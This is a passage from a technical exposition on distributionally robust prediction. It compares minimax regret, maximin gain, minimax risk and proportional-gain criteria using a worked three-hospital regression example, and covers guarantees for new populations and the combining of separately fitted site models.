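Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, argue that a predictor should stay close to the true conditional mean of the response in the worst population. Minimising the largest loss can fail badly at this when some populations are very noisy. They show that minimising the largest regret achieves this goal for squared loss, as the formula $\|f - f_k\|^2$ implies. They also propose a different objective with the same goal that takes less computation when there are many populations.

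Still, raw error is the right measure for some purposes. A patient whose relatives have arranged leave for the wrong week doesn't care whether noise or a poor predictor caused the error. Someone who has to promise that the mean squared error will stay below a limit in every hospital needs the minimax-risk predictor, which achieves the lowest possible limit. Raw error also requires no estimate of the baseline risk, and with small samples, errors in that estimate add noise to the regret. In the example, however, the lowest limit is 16, and the minimax-risk predictor is fitted almost entirely to C, whose risk is 16 even with its own predictor.

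### Gain over a fixed baseline

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, proposed maximising the smallest gain for linear regression. They called the resulting coefficients the maximin effect. With zero as the baseline predictor and shared covariates, the gain in population $k$ is

$$V_k(f) = \mathbb{E}_k[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = \|f_k\|^2 - \|f - f_k\|^2.$$

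The noise level cancels because it is part of both risks, as it does in regret. If the response has mean zero in each population, the gain is the variance that the predictor explains.

The maximin-gain predictor is the point of the convex hull nearest to zero. Call this point $h$. Because the hull is convex and $h$ is its nearest point, $\mathbb{E}[h(X)f_k(X)] \ge \|h\|^2$ for every $k$. Writing the gain as $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)f_k(X)] - \|f\|^2$ then shows that $h$ gains at least $\|h\|^2$ in every population. No predictor can guarantee more. Since $h$ is a weighted average of the response functions, we can average any predictor's gains with the same weights, and the result is

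$$2\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)h(X)] - \|f\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - \|f - h\|^2,$$

which is at most $\|h\|^2$.

In the example, the nearest point is A's own best predictor, (1, 0), which gains 1 in A, 9 in B and 3 in C. The largest possible gain is only 1 in A, compared with 25 in B, and any step from (1, 0) towards B would reduce the gain in A.

Maximin gain's pull towards zero removes effects that change sign between populations. Suppose two hospitals have coefficients (2, 3) and (2, −1). Maximin gain selects (2, 0), which keeps the common effect of the first covariate and drops the second covariate. Minimax regret selects the midpoint, (2, 1). Wang and colleagues present the removal of such effects as an advantage because the predictor retains what the populations share, and it is one for someone looking for associations that hold everywhere. But Mo and colleagues note that the maximin-gain predictor is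 zero for everyone if the covariates are uncorrelated with the response in a single population, or even in some mixture of populations. If A's coefficients were (0, 0), B would have to give up a possible gain of 25 for the sake of a hospital that no predictor could help.

Wang and colleagues extend their result from a baseline of zero to any fixed function, and the solution is then the point in the hull nearest to that function. If the three hospitals already use $3x_1$, which is in the hull, the maximin-gain predictor is $3x_1$ again. The same happens if the baseline is the pooled predictor, which is also a weighted average. No predictor improves on it in every population, so the maximin-gain predictor is the baseline itself.

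Gain has a computational advantage over regret when the analyst knows something about future populations. Suppose she believes that a new hospital's response function is a weighted average of the known ones, with weights in some convex set. Wang and colleagues show that finding the maximin-gain predictor is still an ordinary convex problem. Minimax regret requires finding the centre of the smallest ball containing all the allowed averages, which is NP-hard for general convex sets but tractable for finite sets and for sets with flat sides, such as the set of weights that put at least 20% on A.

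They also find it odd that the minimax-regret predictor can be unaffected by how uncertain the analyst is. Suppose the best guess is equal weights, which gives (2.67, 0.33), and the analyst allows every response function within a distance of 0.3. The minimax-regret predictor stays at (2.67, 0.33), as it would for any smaller distance, while the maximin-gain predictor moves 0.3 towards zero, to about (2.37, 0.30). This criticism is weaker than the computational point. If the uncertainty is the same in all directions, the centre is a sensible choice, and the maximin-gain predictor moves away from it only because the baseline happens to be zero.

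### What each criterion is invariant to

Mo and colleagues compare the methods by asking which changes in the data do not affect the predictor. Their results are for linear regression with unlimited data.

| Method | Unaffected by training shares | Unaffected by noise levels | Moves with a common effect | Collapses onto one population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No | Yes | Yes | If it supplies all the data |
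| Minimax risk | Yes | No | Yes | If its noise dominates |
| Maximin gain | Yes | Yes | No | If its response function is zero |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if all have the same coefficients |

The fourth column refers to regression equivariance. Mo and colleagues show why maximin gain lacks it, using two populations and one covariate whose coefficient is 1 in one population and −1 in the other. Both maximin gain and minimax regret select 0. Adding $\delta$ to both coefficients moves the minimax-regret choice to $\delta$. The maximin-gain choice stays at 0 until $\delta$ exceeds 1 in size, and is then 1 closer to zero than $\delta$. The population that determines the maximin-gain choice also changes with $\delta$, although the two coefficients always differ by 2.

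Under maximin gain, one population alone determines the prediction whenever its response function is the point in the hull nearest to zero, as A's is in the example. The response function does not have to be zero for this to happen.

Their simulations agree with the table. They drew coefficients for 100 training populations, mostly from a small ball and sometimes from a larger one, with 1,000 observations per population, and tested each method on 10,000 new populations. As they made the noise levels more unequal, the worst regret of the minimax-risk predictor rose substantially, while that of the other methods held steady. Adding a common effect to all the coefficients made the worst regret of the maximin-gain predictor unstable. Minimax regret had the lowest worst regret overall, but that is also the quantity it minimises. On each of the other measures, the method that optimises it did about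 best.

The table has a similar limitation. Minimax regret passes every test in it but fails some other tests that are just as reasonable.

### When minimax regret does worse than no model

One such test is whether a population would be better off without the shared predictor. In A, the minimax-regret predictor (3, 0) has a risk of 5, and predicting zero has a risk of 2. Hospital A would do better to ignore the patients' records and predict the average stay. Maximin gain rules this out. Zero gains nothing anywhere, so if zero is in the model class, the largest achievable minimum gain can't be negative. (Minimax risk fails the test here as well, since (2, 1) has a risk of 3 in A.)

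Mo and colleagues limit the damage in their Proposition 5. Let $V^*$ be the smallest gain of the maximin-gain predictor and $R^*$ the worst regret of the minimax-regret predictor $f^{\mathrm{reg}}$. Then

$$V^* - \min_k V_k(f^{\mathrm{reg}}) \;\le\; R^*.$$

The gain of $f^{\mathrm{reg}}$ in population $k$ is $\|f_k\|^2$ minus its regret, so it is at least $\|f_k\|^2 - R^*$. No predictor gains more than $\|f_k\|^2$ in population $k$, so $V^*$ is at most the smallest $\|f_k\|^2$. Therefore $V^*$ exceeds the smallest gain of $f^{\mathrm{reg}}$ by at most $R^*$. In the example, the gains of (3, 0) are −3, 21 and 3, and the bound holds with equality because 1 − (−3) = 4.

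The result is reassuring if the populations are similar enough for $R^*$ to be small compared with $V^*$. Here $R^* = 4$ and $V^* = 1$, so that condition fails. One can instead require every hospital's gain to be at least zero, and minimise the worst regret among the predictors that remain. A's regret can then be at most 1, which leads to the predictor (2, 0), with regrets of 1, 9 and 1. B's regret rises from 4 to 9. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on whether predicting the average is a real alternative for A or only a convenient reference point.

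### Dependence on the menu

Another objection concerns predictors that nobody chooses. Agarwal and Zhang's Example 1 has two populations and three available predictors. The predictors have the risks below, where $\varepsilon$ is small and positive.

| | Risk in 1 | Risk in 2 | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.5 + $\varepsilon$ | 0.4 | 0.5 + $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

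The baseline risk is 0 in the first population, from $f_1$, and 0.4 in the second, from $f_3$. The worst regrets of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 + $\varepsilon$, so minimax regret selects $f_2$. Minimax risk selects $f_3$, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. $f_3$ is only $\varepsilon$ worse than $f_2$ in the first population and far better in the second.

If $f_1$, which neither method selected, is removed, the baseline risk in the first population rises to 0.5. The regrets of $f_2$ become 0 and 0.5, and those of $f_3$ become $\varepsilon$ and 0, so minimax regret now selects $f_3$. The regret ranking of $f_2$ and $f_3$ therefore depends on whether $f_1$ is available, even though $f_1$ is not selected when it is. Minimax risk can't reverse a ranking this way, because removing one predictor doesn't change the risks of the others. Maximin gain can't either,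 as long as its baseline predictor stays fixed.

Herman Chernoff made this objection to minimax regret in 1954, in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions*. He felt that under a reasonable criterion, an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He also complained that a tiny advantage in one state of the world could outweigh a considerable advantage in another, as $\varepsilon$ in the example's first population outweighs 0.5 in its second. But this second complaint applies to any rule that depends only on a maximum, including minimax risk.

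Manski replies that Chernoff reported a feeling and gave no argument for it. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who held that one can't judge such consistency conditions without considering the context of the choice. This reply has some merit in prediction. $f_1$ is irrelevant as a candidate, but it shows that an error of 0 is possible in the first population. Without it, the lowest achievable error there appears to be 0.5. A criterion that compares each population's error with the lowest it could have had must take account of what is achievable. The reply is less convincing if $f_1$'s low risk is an accident of the sample, and Agarwal and Zhang mention overfitting as a possible reason for cases like this.

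The example also relies on having very few predictors to choose from. Suppose one may choose at random, using $f_1$ with probability 5/11 and $f_3$ with probability 6/11. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the regret is about 0.27 in both populations, far below the 0.5 of $f_2$. Minimax regret therefore doesn't select $f_2$ when mixtures are allowed, and $f_1$ is no longer irrelevant.

Allowing mixtures doesn't remove the dependence entirely. With A, B and C, capping the first coefficient at 4 moves the minimax-regret predictor to (2.875, 0), although (3, 0) is still available. The dependence disappears when the class contains every response function, because adding or removing other predictors then can't change the baseline risks. Chernoff's objection is therefore strongest when the class is too simple for the data. In that case, the analyst should check whether a richer class changes the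 answer.

### Sharing the gain in proportion

A unit of squared error may not mean the same thing in every population. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose measuring how much of its possible gain each population receives,

$$\rho_k(f) = \frac{R_k(f_0) - R_k(f)}{R_k(f_0) - R_k^*},$$

and making the smallest of these shares as large as possible. A share of 0 means that the predictor is no better than the baseline predictor, and 1 means that it is as good as the population's own best.

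In the example, the possible gains over zero are 1 in A, 25 in B and 5 in C. The solution is on the line between A and B, where

$$(b_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(5 - b_1)^2}{25},$$

which gives the coefficients (1.67, 0). A and B each receive 5/9 of their possible gain and C receives 7/9. For comparison, minimax regret gives B 84% and A −300%, and maximin gain gives A 100% and B 36%. The regrets under the new predictor are 0.4, 11.1 and 1.1.

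Han and colleagues justify the criterion with bargaining theory, treating the populations as parties that must agree on one predictor. If the talks fail, everyone gets the baseline predictor. Equal shares of the possible gain are the solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed for such problems in 1975. For two parties, it is the only solution that satisfies four conditions:

- no other predictor is better for one party without being worse for the other;
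- the parties' names don't matter;
- multiplying one party's losses by a constant doesn't change the result;
- enlarging the model class doesn't hurt a party if the other's best achievable risk stays the same.

Minimax regret violates the third condition. If an error in B counted twice as much as the same error in A, the minimax-regret predictor would move towards B, while the proportional one would not change. With more than two parties, no solution satisfies all four conditions, so Han and colleagues weaken the last one.

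Like maximin gain, the proportional criterion guarantees that no population does worse than it would under the baseline predictor, provided that this predictor is in the class. The main example predicts income from age among full-time workers in North Dakota, using the 2018 American Community Survey. Using age can reduce error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible gain and white workers −74%. The proportional criterion gives both groups 57%.

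These percentages make minimax regret look worse than the underlying errors do. If the possible gain is 1 for non-white workers and 0.1 for white workers, their regrets under minimax regret are 0.18 and 0.174, which are almost equal, as intended. Under the proportional criterion, both groups lose 43% of their possible gain, so their regrets are 0.43 and 0.043. Compared with minimax regret, the proportional criterion lowers white workers' error by about 0.13 and raises non-white workers' error by 0.25.

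North Dakota is also an extreme case. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping (by sex or by race) and a single predictive feature. The possible gains differed between groups by more than a factor of two in 26% of the combinations and were within about 25% of each other in 27%. When the model used four features instead of one, the gap between the racial groups in North Dakota shrank from a factor of ten to about three. Large differences are therefore fairly common in these data, but simple models exaggerate them.

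Dividing by the possible gain causes problems when that gain is tiny. Suppose A's coefficients were (0.1, 0), making its possible gain 0.01. The proportional solution would be about (0.2, 0), and A and B would each receive 8% of their possible gain. B would lose 23 of its 25 units to preserve less than a thousandth of a unit in A. Minimax regret would select (2.55, 0), with a regret of 6 in both. The error bound that Han and colleagues prove for finite samples also grows in inverse proportion to the smallest possible gain, so the ratio is least reliable where it has the most influence. The proportional criterion also depends on the menu, because the possible gain does. With A's original coefficients, capping the first coefficient at 4 moves the solution's first coefficient from 1.67 to 1.65.

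### Choosing a criterion

Han and colleagues write that "no single fairness criterion dominates all others", and the example supports them because each method is best by its own measure. The choice of method therefore has to depend on what the predictor is for.

Regret suits hospitals that would otherwise each use their own model, if a squared day of error does about the same harm in each. It also suits cases where noise levels differ a lot and there is no obvious default prediction. If the hospitals have no models and currently plan with the average stay, gain over that average suits them better, and a hospital that ends up worse off than with the average has a good reason to leave. Dividing by the possible gain makes sense if outcomes or the harm from errors aren't comparable across populations, provided every population has a lot to gain.

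Raw error is suitable for guarantees about total error, whatever its source. It is also suitable when the populations have nearly equal noise levels, because it then gives almost the same predictor as regret. In the example, the two criteria give the same predictor until C's noise level exceeds three times that of the others.

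## Which new populations the guarantee covers

The predictor (3, 0) has a regret of at most 4 in hospitals A, B and C. But people will often use it on other populations, such as the combined patients of all three hospitals, a fourth hospital, or every hospital in a country. Whether the limit of 4 still holds depends on how the new population relates to the original three.

### Mixtures of the training populations

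Suppose an insurer forecasts stays for patients from all the training hospitals, with a share $q_k$ of them in hospital $k$, and its records do not name the hospital. The insurer's population is a mixture of the training populations. Its risk is the weighted average of theirs,

$$R_q(f) = \sum_k q_k R_k(f).$$

The baseline risk behaves differently. The insurer must use one predictor for everyone, whereas the average of the hospitals' own baselines, $\sum_k q_k R_k^*$, allows a separate predictor for each. The insurer's baseline is therefore at least as high as that average, and subtracting it gives

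$$\text{Regret}_q(f) \;\le\; \sum_k q_k\, \text{Regret}_k(f) \;\le\; \max_k \text{Regret}_k(f).$$

The core of Theorem 3 of Freni and colleagues is that the largest regret over all mixtures of the training populations equals the largest regret over the training populations themselves. Regret is a convex function of the weights $q$, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible weights, where all the weight is on one training population, such as a single hospital.

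The proof doesn't need shared covariates, squared loss or a convex model class. But the guarantee adds nothing to the original problem, because letting an opponent choose any mixture of the training populations leaves the minimax-regret problem unchanged. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) makes the same point about raw error.

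With shared covariates, one can calculate the regret on a mixture exactly. A patient's covariates then give no hint of the hospital, so the mean response at every $x$ is the weighted average $f_q(x) = \sum_k q_k f_k(x)$. Responses vary around this mean because of the noise within each hospital and because the hospitals' response functions differ. If the model class contains $f_q$, the baseline risk is the sum of the two,

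$$R_q^* = \sum_k q_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k q_k \|f_q - f_k\|^2.$$

The risk of $f$ is $\sum_k q_k(\|f - f_k\|^2 + \sigma_k^2)$. Subtracting the baseline cancels the noise and leaves

$$\text{Regret}_q(f) = \sum_k q_k \|f - f_k\|^2 - \sum_k q_k \|f_q - f_k\|^2 = \|f - f_q\|^2.$$

The regret on a mixture is the average of the hospitals' regrets minus the spread of their response functions. The dual problem maximises this spread, $D(q)$.

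If half the insurer's patients are in A and half in B, the average regret of (3, 0) is 4 and the spread is also 4, so its regret on the insurer's patients is zero. Its risk is 5, and no predictor that ignores the hospital can do better. Recording the hospital's name would lower the risk to 1. With equal shares from all three hospitals, the regret of (3, 0) is only 0.22.

The limit of 4 therefore applies to an insurer whose patients all come from A or all from B. An insurer that expects a broad mixture gives up some accuracy on that mixture to guard against cases it doesn't expect.

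### New populations between the old ones

A fourth hospital is usually not a mixture of the others. Suppose its coefficients are (2, 0) and its noise level is 1. A mixture of three quarters A and one quarter B has the same response function but a noise level of 4. For a patient with $x_1 = 2$, responses cluster around 2 and 10 in the mixture, but around 4 in the fourth hospital.

Any predictor still has the same regret in both populations, because they differ only in noise level, which cancels in the regret. The guarantee for mixtures thus extends to every population that has the same covariate distribution and a response function in the convex hull of the training ones. Freni and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 6, but they also assume that the model class contains the whole hull. The comparison with mixtures shows that the bound on regret holds without that assumption, which is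 needed only to write the regret as $\|f - f_q\|^2$.

A limit on raw error in the training populations carries over to their mixtures, but not to every population in the hull. For example, if a new hospital has C's response function and a noise level of 25, the minimax-risk predictor (2, 1) has a risk of 25 there, although its risk is at most 16 in the training hospitals. Its regret in the new hospital is zero, so all of that risk comes from noise. Freni and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind, and show that the raw-error limit does extend to the hull if all noise levels are equal. It is enough that the new population is no noisier than the mixture with the same weights. For a noisier population in the hull, the risk is still at most the regret limit plus the population's noise level, which for (3, 0) is 4 plus the noise level.

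The condition on the covariates matters more. Suppose a new hospital has A's response function, but $X_1$ has variance 4 instead of 1, perhaps because the hospital admits both younger and older patients. The regret of (3, 0) there is $(3-1)^2 \times 4 = 16$, four times the limit. If the analyst knows the new hospital's covariates, she can measure all distances over them, as Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues also require that every kind of patient in the new population occurs at every training site, because a site's response function would be a guess for any kind of patient missing there.

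Zhang and colleagues call the convex-hull assumption mild. They compare it to the synthetic control method in economics, which represents a region affected by a policy as a weighted average of unaffected regions, and value the assumption because it avoids extrapolating beyond the differences already seen. The assumption is more restrictive when there are many covariates and few sites. The hull of five response functions has at most four dimensions, so with twelve coefficients, almost any small change puts a new hospital's response function outside the hull.

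### Narrowing the set with prior knowledge

If the full set of mixtures is too broad, one can restrict the weights. Suppose the insurer knows that at least 20% of its patients will come from each of the three hospitals. The allowed weights then form a smaller triangle, whose corners give one hospital 60% and the other two 20% each. The response functions at these corners are (2, 0.2), (3.6, 0.2) and (2.4, 0.6), and the centre of the smallest circle around them is (2.8, 0.2).

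| | Unrestricted choice (3, 0) | Restricted choice (2.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst regret if each share is at least 20% | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Worst regret over all mixtures | 4 | 4.88 |

The restriction helps if it is right and does some harm if it is wrong. Most of the fall from 4 to 0.64 comes from narrowing the guarantee, and only the step from 1.04 to 0.64 comes from changing the predictor.

Zhang and colleagues show that this method works whenever the allowed weights form a polytope, a set with flat sides and finitely many corners. The weighted average at each corner becomes a new training population in the usual quadratic programme. Minimum shares like those above produce only as many corners as there are populations, but a maximum share can produce far more. Zhang and colleagues suggest a maximum share to stop one site from dominating. With 100 sites and a maximum of 10%, every choice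 of ten equally weighted sites is a corner, so there are more than 17 trillion corners.

The problem is NP-hard for general convex sets of weights, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Wang and colleagues give the example of an intersection of several ellipsoids, which could arise from combining several uncertain estimates of the shares.

Regret is convex in the mixture weights, so finding a predictor's worst regret means maximising a convex function. The maximum lies at an extreme point of the set of allowed weights. This makes the problem easy for the full set of mixtures, which has only $K$ extreme points, but difficult for a set with curved sides, which has infinitely many. Raw error and gain over a fixed baseline are linear in the weights, so finding their worst mixture is an ordinary convex problem.

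Some curved sets, such as a ball around a best guess, are still easy. An analyst with a difficult set can enclose it in a slightly larger polytope with few corners. The resulting limit on regret is valid for the original set, though it may be higher than necessary.

### A population outside the hull

Suppose a new hospital D has the same covariates as the other three and coefficients $(3, d)$, so the regret of $(3, 0)$ in D is $d^2$. For $d$ between 0 and ⅔, D is in the convex hull and the guarantee covers it. For $d$ between ⅔ and 2, D is outside the hull but inside the smallest circle around A, B and C, so the regret is still at most 4. Mo and colleagues describe this circle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as the set of all coefficients whose regret doesn't exceed the worst training regret. The guarantee for the minimax-regret predictor therefore covers more than the hull.

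The limit fails once $d$ exceeds 2. At $d = 4$ the regret is 16, which could not have been calculated from A, B and C alone. The predictor does not use the second covariate because it has no effect in A or B and only a moderate one in C.

The ranking of the methods can also change. At $d = 4$, the minimax-risk predictor (2, 1) has a regret of 10 in D, and the pooled predictor (1.5, 0.1) has 17.5. The minimax-risk predictor has the lower regret here only because C's noise happened to shift it toward D. If D were among the training populations, the minimax-regret predictor would be (3, 1.5), with a worst regret of 6.25.

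If a new response function lies at a distance $\delta$ from the hull, the triangle inequality limits the regret to

$$\big(\sqrt{R^*} + \delta\big)^2,$$

where $R^*$ is the worst training regret. A hospital with coefficients (5.5, 0), half a unit beyond B, reaches this limit exactly, with a regret of 6.25. So a small departure from the hull does limited damage, but $\delta$ is unknown until the new hospital has data on its responses.

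Letting weights become slightly negative, while they still sum to one, extends some protection beyond the hull. Rosenfeld and colleagues examine this for raw error, with a fixed lower limit on each weight. A negative weight on a whole distribution can give some outcomes a negative probability, so the result may not describe any possible population. Averages of response functions don't have this problem. If every weight may fall to −0.1, the triangle formed by A, B and C grows by 30% around its centre of gravity. The minimax-regret predictor moves to (3.1, −0.1), and its worst regret over the larger triangle is 6.76, compared with 7.3 for (3, 0).

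This protects against new populations that differ in the same ways as the old ones, but to a greater degree. It does not help with D at $d = 4$, where the regret rises to 16.8. Rosenfeld and colleagues also study a repeated version of the problem, in which the predictor can change after each new population. In this version, they prove that doing well on all combinations with slightly negative weights is NP-hard, though statistically not much harder than doing well on ordinary mixtures.

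### Unseen populations from the same source

If there are many training hospitals, they may represent the hospitals not yet seen. Mo and colleagues treat the training populations as $K$ independent draws from a larger source, which they call a super-population. They aim to minimise the worst regret over every population this source can produce.

Their Theorem 7 limits how far the fitted predictor falls short of this aim, with high probability. Part of the shortfall comes from having finitely many patients per hospital, which "Sample sizes, noisy baselines and checking the fitted predictor" takes up. The rest comes from having finitely many hospitals. For a model class of fixed complexity, it is of order

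$$\left(\frac{\log K}{K}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ describes how rare near-worst populations are. For every predictor, Mo and colleagues require that a randomly drawn population has a regret within $\nu t$ of that predictor's worst regret with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-t^\alpha}$$

for all small $t$, where $\nu$ is a fixed scale. This probability is roughly $t^\alpha$. At $t = 0.1$, it is about one in ten if $\alpha = 1$, one in a hundred if $\alpha = 2$, and one in ten thousand if $\alpha = 4$.

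The rate comes from bounding the chance that all $K$ draws miss the near-worst populations. This chance is at most $e^{-K t^\alpha}$, which becomes small once $t$ is somewhat larger than $K^{-1/\alpha}$. The logarithm appears because the bound has to hold for all predictors at once, since the choice of predictor depends on the draws. The table gives $(\log K/K)^{1/\alpha}$ without the constants, so only the changes down a column are meaningful.

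| Number of populations | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

In linear regression, $\alpha$ can easily be large. Mo and colleagues' sufficient condition is that, for every possible population, a random draw has a fair chance of landing close to it. If the coefficients are spread evenly over a region with $p$ dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance $t$ shrinks like $t^p$, so $\alpha$ equals $p$. With five coefficients, going from 100 to 400 hospitals then cuts the term by only about a fifth. This is somewhat pessimistic, because a draw only needs to have nearly the worst regret, even if it doesn't resemble the worst population.

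The average is easier to learn because every hospital contributes to it. For a given predictor with bounded regrets, the average over $K$ random hospitals has an error of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, however the hospitals are distributed. The maximum depends on the few hospitals near the edge, and its error shrinks more slowly when $\alpha$ is above 2. (Below 2 it can shrink faster, so the worst case isn't always the harder one.)

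Suppose 1% of all hospitals resemble B and the rest resemble A or C. A sample of 100 hospitals has a 37% chance of containing none like B. With such a sample, the minimax-regret predictor is (1.5, 0.5), halfway between A and C, and its worst regret appears to be 0.5, but its regret in hospitals like B is 12.5. Hospitals like B raise the average regret by only about 0.12.

Covering most new populations is a more modest aim than covering all of them, and it does not depend on $\alpha$. Consider linear predictors with $p$ coefficients and shared covariates, and suppose that $K + 1$ hospitals come independently from the same source. The last hospital lies outside the smallest ball around the first $K$ only if removing it would change the ball around all $K + 1$. At most $p + 1$ hospitals can have this property, because $p + 1$ are enough to fix the ball, and each hospital is equally likely to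 come last. The chance that a new hospital's regret exceeds the worst training regret is therefore at most

$$\frac{p+1}{K+1},$$

leaving aside errors in estimating the response functions. With five coefficients and 100 hospitals, that is about 6%. But the calculation gives no limit on the regret in the hospitals that fall outside.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, prove a much more general result of this kind for classification. They choose the classifier whose largest error rate over the sampled populations is smallest. If some classifier in the class keeps its error rate a little below a threshold $\tau$ in every population, then with high probability the share of unseen populations where the chosen one exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

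$$\frac{d \log^2 K}{K}.$$

Here $d$, the domain shattering dimension, measures how freely the classifiers can do well in some populations and badly in others. It is the size of the largest set of populations such that, for every subset, some classifier has an error rate clearly below $\tau$ in the subset and above $\tau$ in the rest. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, if the family of possible populations is slightly enlarged. They use raw error, but the argument uses only one number for each classifier in each population, so regret could replace error if one can estimate it accurately.

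A low average error, by contrast, can hide large failures. A classifier with an average error of 0.25 might make no mistakes in three quarters of the populations and be wrong about every case in the remaining quarter. Pooling would select this classifier over one with an error of 0.3 in every population.

The simulations by Mo and colleagues fit the theory. With 25 training populations, increasing the sample in each from 100 to 1,600 lowered the worst regret on new populations at first, but then it levelled off. With 1,000 observations in each, increasing the number of populations from 25 to 400 kept lowering it. Once the samples are reasonably large, then, adding a hospital reduces the worst regret more than adding patients from the same hospitals.

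All of these results for unseen populations assume that the training populations are drawn at random from the same source as the new ones. The simulations satisfy this assumption by design. A hospital research network may not, because the hospitals that join are often large teaching hospitals with good records. If the network never admits a small rural hospital, we can't learn from its data how the predictor performs in one, however many other hospitals join.

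## Combining models fitted separately in each population

The quadratic programme for the weights depends on the response functions only through their average products. The true functions are unknown in practice, but each hospital can estimate its own. Replacing the true functions with these estimates gives a five-step procedure.

1. Fit a model $\hat f_k$ to the data from each population $k$. Any method will do, and different populations may use different ones.
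2. Take one sample of covariate values, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and compute every model's prediction at every $x_j$.
3. Average the products of the predictions, $\hat G_{kl} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \hat f_k(x_j)\,\hat f_l(x_j)$.
4. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that maximise $\sum_k \gamma_k \hat G_{kk} - \sum_{k,l}\gamma_k\gamma_l \hat G_{kl}$.
5. Predict with the weighted average, $\hat f(x) = \sum_k \gamma_k \hat f_k(x)$.

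The sample in the second step needs no responses, so it can be large. If the covariates are shared, the analyst can pool the patients from all the hospitals. If the predictor is intended for one new hospital, she should use that hospital's patients.

With perfect models and a very large sample, the matrix for A, B and C is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 & 2 \\ 5 & 25 & 10 \\ 2 & 10 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

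The entry for B and C, for example, is the average of $5X_1(2X_1 + X_2)$, which is 10. With weights ½, ½ and 0, the first sum in step 4 is 13 and the second is 9. The difference is 4, the worst regret found earlier by drawing the circle. The regret in hospital $k$ is $G_{kk} - 2\sum_l \gamma_l G_{kl} + 9$, which is 1 − 6 + 9 = 4 in A, 25 − 30 + 9 = 4 in B and 5 − 12 + 9 = 2 in C.

Each hospital keeps its patient records and sends only its fitted model, once, to whoever holds the covariate sample and combines the models. Wang and colleagues point out that this suits American hospitals, because the HIPAA Privacy Rule restricts the sharing of patient-level data between sites. The privacy protection depends on the type of model, since a linear model is a short list of coefficients but a nearest-neighbour model contains the patient records themselves.

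### Treatment effects from several sites

Zhang and colleagues have a further reason to combine fitted models. They want to predict how much a treatment changes the outcome for a person with given covariates. Each person either receives the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes the individual effect, and one can't compute a prediction's squared error and minimise it directly. One can still estimate the average effect at site $k$ for people with covariates $x$, written $\tau_k(x)$. This requires that, among people with the same covariates, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it, and that everyone had some chance of receiving it and some chance of not.

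The new population contributes only its covariates. Under the conditions given earlier, the minimax-regret predictor $f^*$ has the same closed form as before, with the effects $\tau_k$ in place of the response functions. The matrix in the quadratic programme is now $\Gamma$, whose entry $\Gamma_{kl}$ is the average of $\tau_k(X)\tau_l(X)$ over the new population.

Their Theorem 2 bounds the distance between the fitted predictor and $f^*$. Let $\delta$ be the largest root mean squared error of the site models over the new population's covariates, $N$ the number of people in the covariate sample, and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. For a fixed number of sites and bounded outcomes, the distance is, with high probability, at most of order

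$$\delta + \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\delta + \delta^2 + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big).$$

The first $\delta$ comes from errors in the site models and the rest from errors in the weights. Since $\delta$ is the error of the worst model, a single small site can make the whole bound loose.

The bound is useless when $\lambda$ is zero, which happens whenever one site's function is a linear combination of the others'. This is common, and it occurs both in the hospital example, where B's response function is five times A's, and in the first of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, where the effects at all ten sites are combinations of the same two functions. The procedure works well in both cases, so the requirement that $\lambda$ be nonzero appears to be a limitation of the proof.

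A cruder argument avoids $\lambda$ altogether. The true centre is within $\sqrt{R^*} + \delta$ of every fitted model, where $R^*$ is the smallest achievable worst regret, so the smallest ball around the fitted models has at most that radius. Each true function is within $\delta$ of its fitted model. The worst regret of the combined predictor is therefore at most

$$\big(\sqrt{R^*} + 2\delta\big)^2,$$

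if the covariate sample is large enough to make the averages accurate. With $R^* = 4$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is 4.84.

The simulations used ten sites, five covariates and 5,000 people in all, plus 10,000 people who supplied the target's covariates. In one setting, the effects had the same form at every site and differed in one coefficient. In the other, three groups of sites had effects of very different forms. Zhang and colleagues compared minimax regret with a single model fitted to the pooled data and with maximin gain over zero, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. Minimax regret had the lowest worst-case error in both settings, though its error was sometimes higher than the other methods' at sites in the middle of the range. When one site had ten times as many people as each of the others, the pooled model's worst-case error depended heavily on which site was the large one, while the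 worst-case errors of minimax regret and maximin gain were stable. The ranking stayed broadly the same with three different ways of estimating the effects, and when the target's covariates had different means from the sites'.

Minimax regret should have the lowest worst regret of the methods compared, because it minimizes that quantity. In the simulations, it still does when each site's effects are estimated from only about 500 people.

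### Microcredit in four countries

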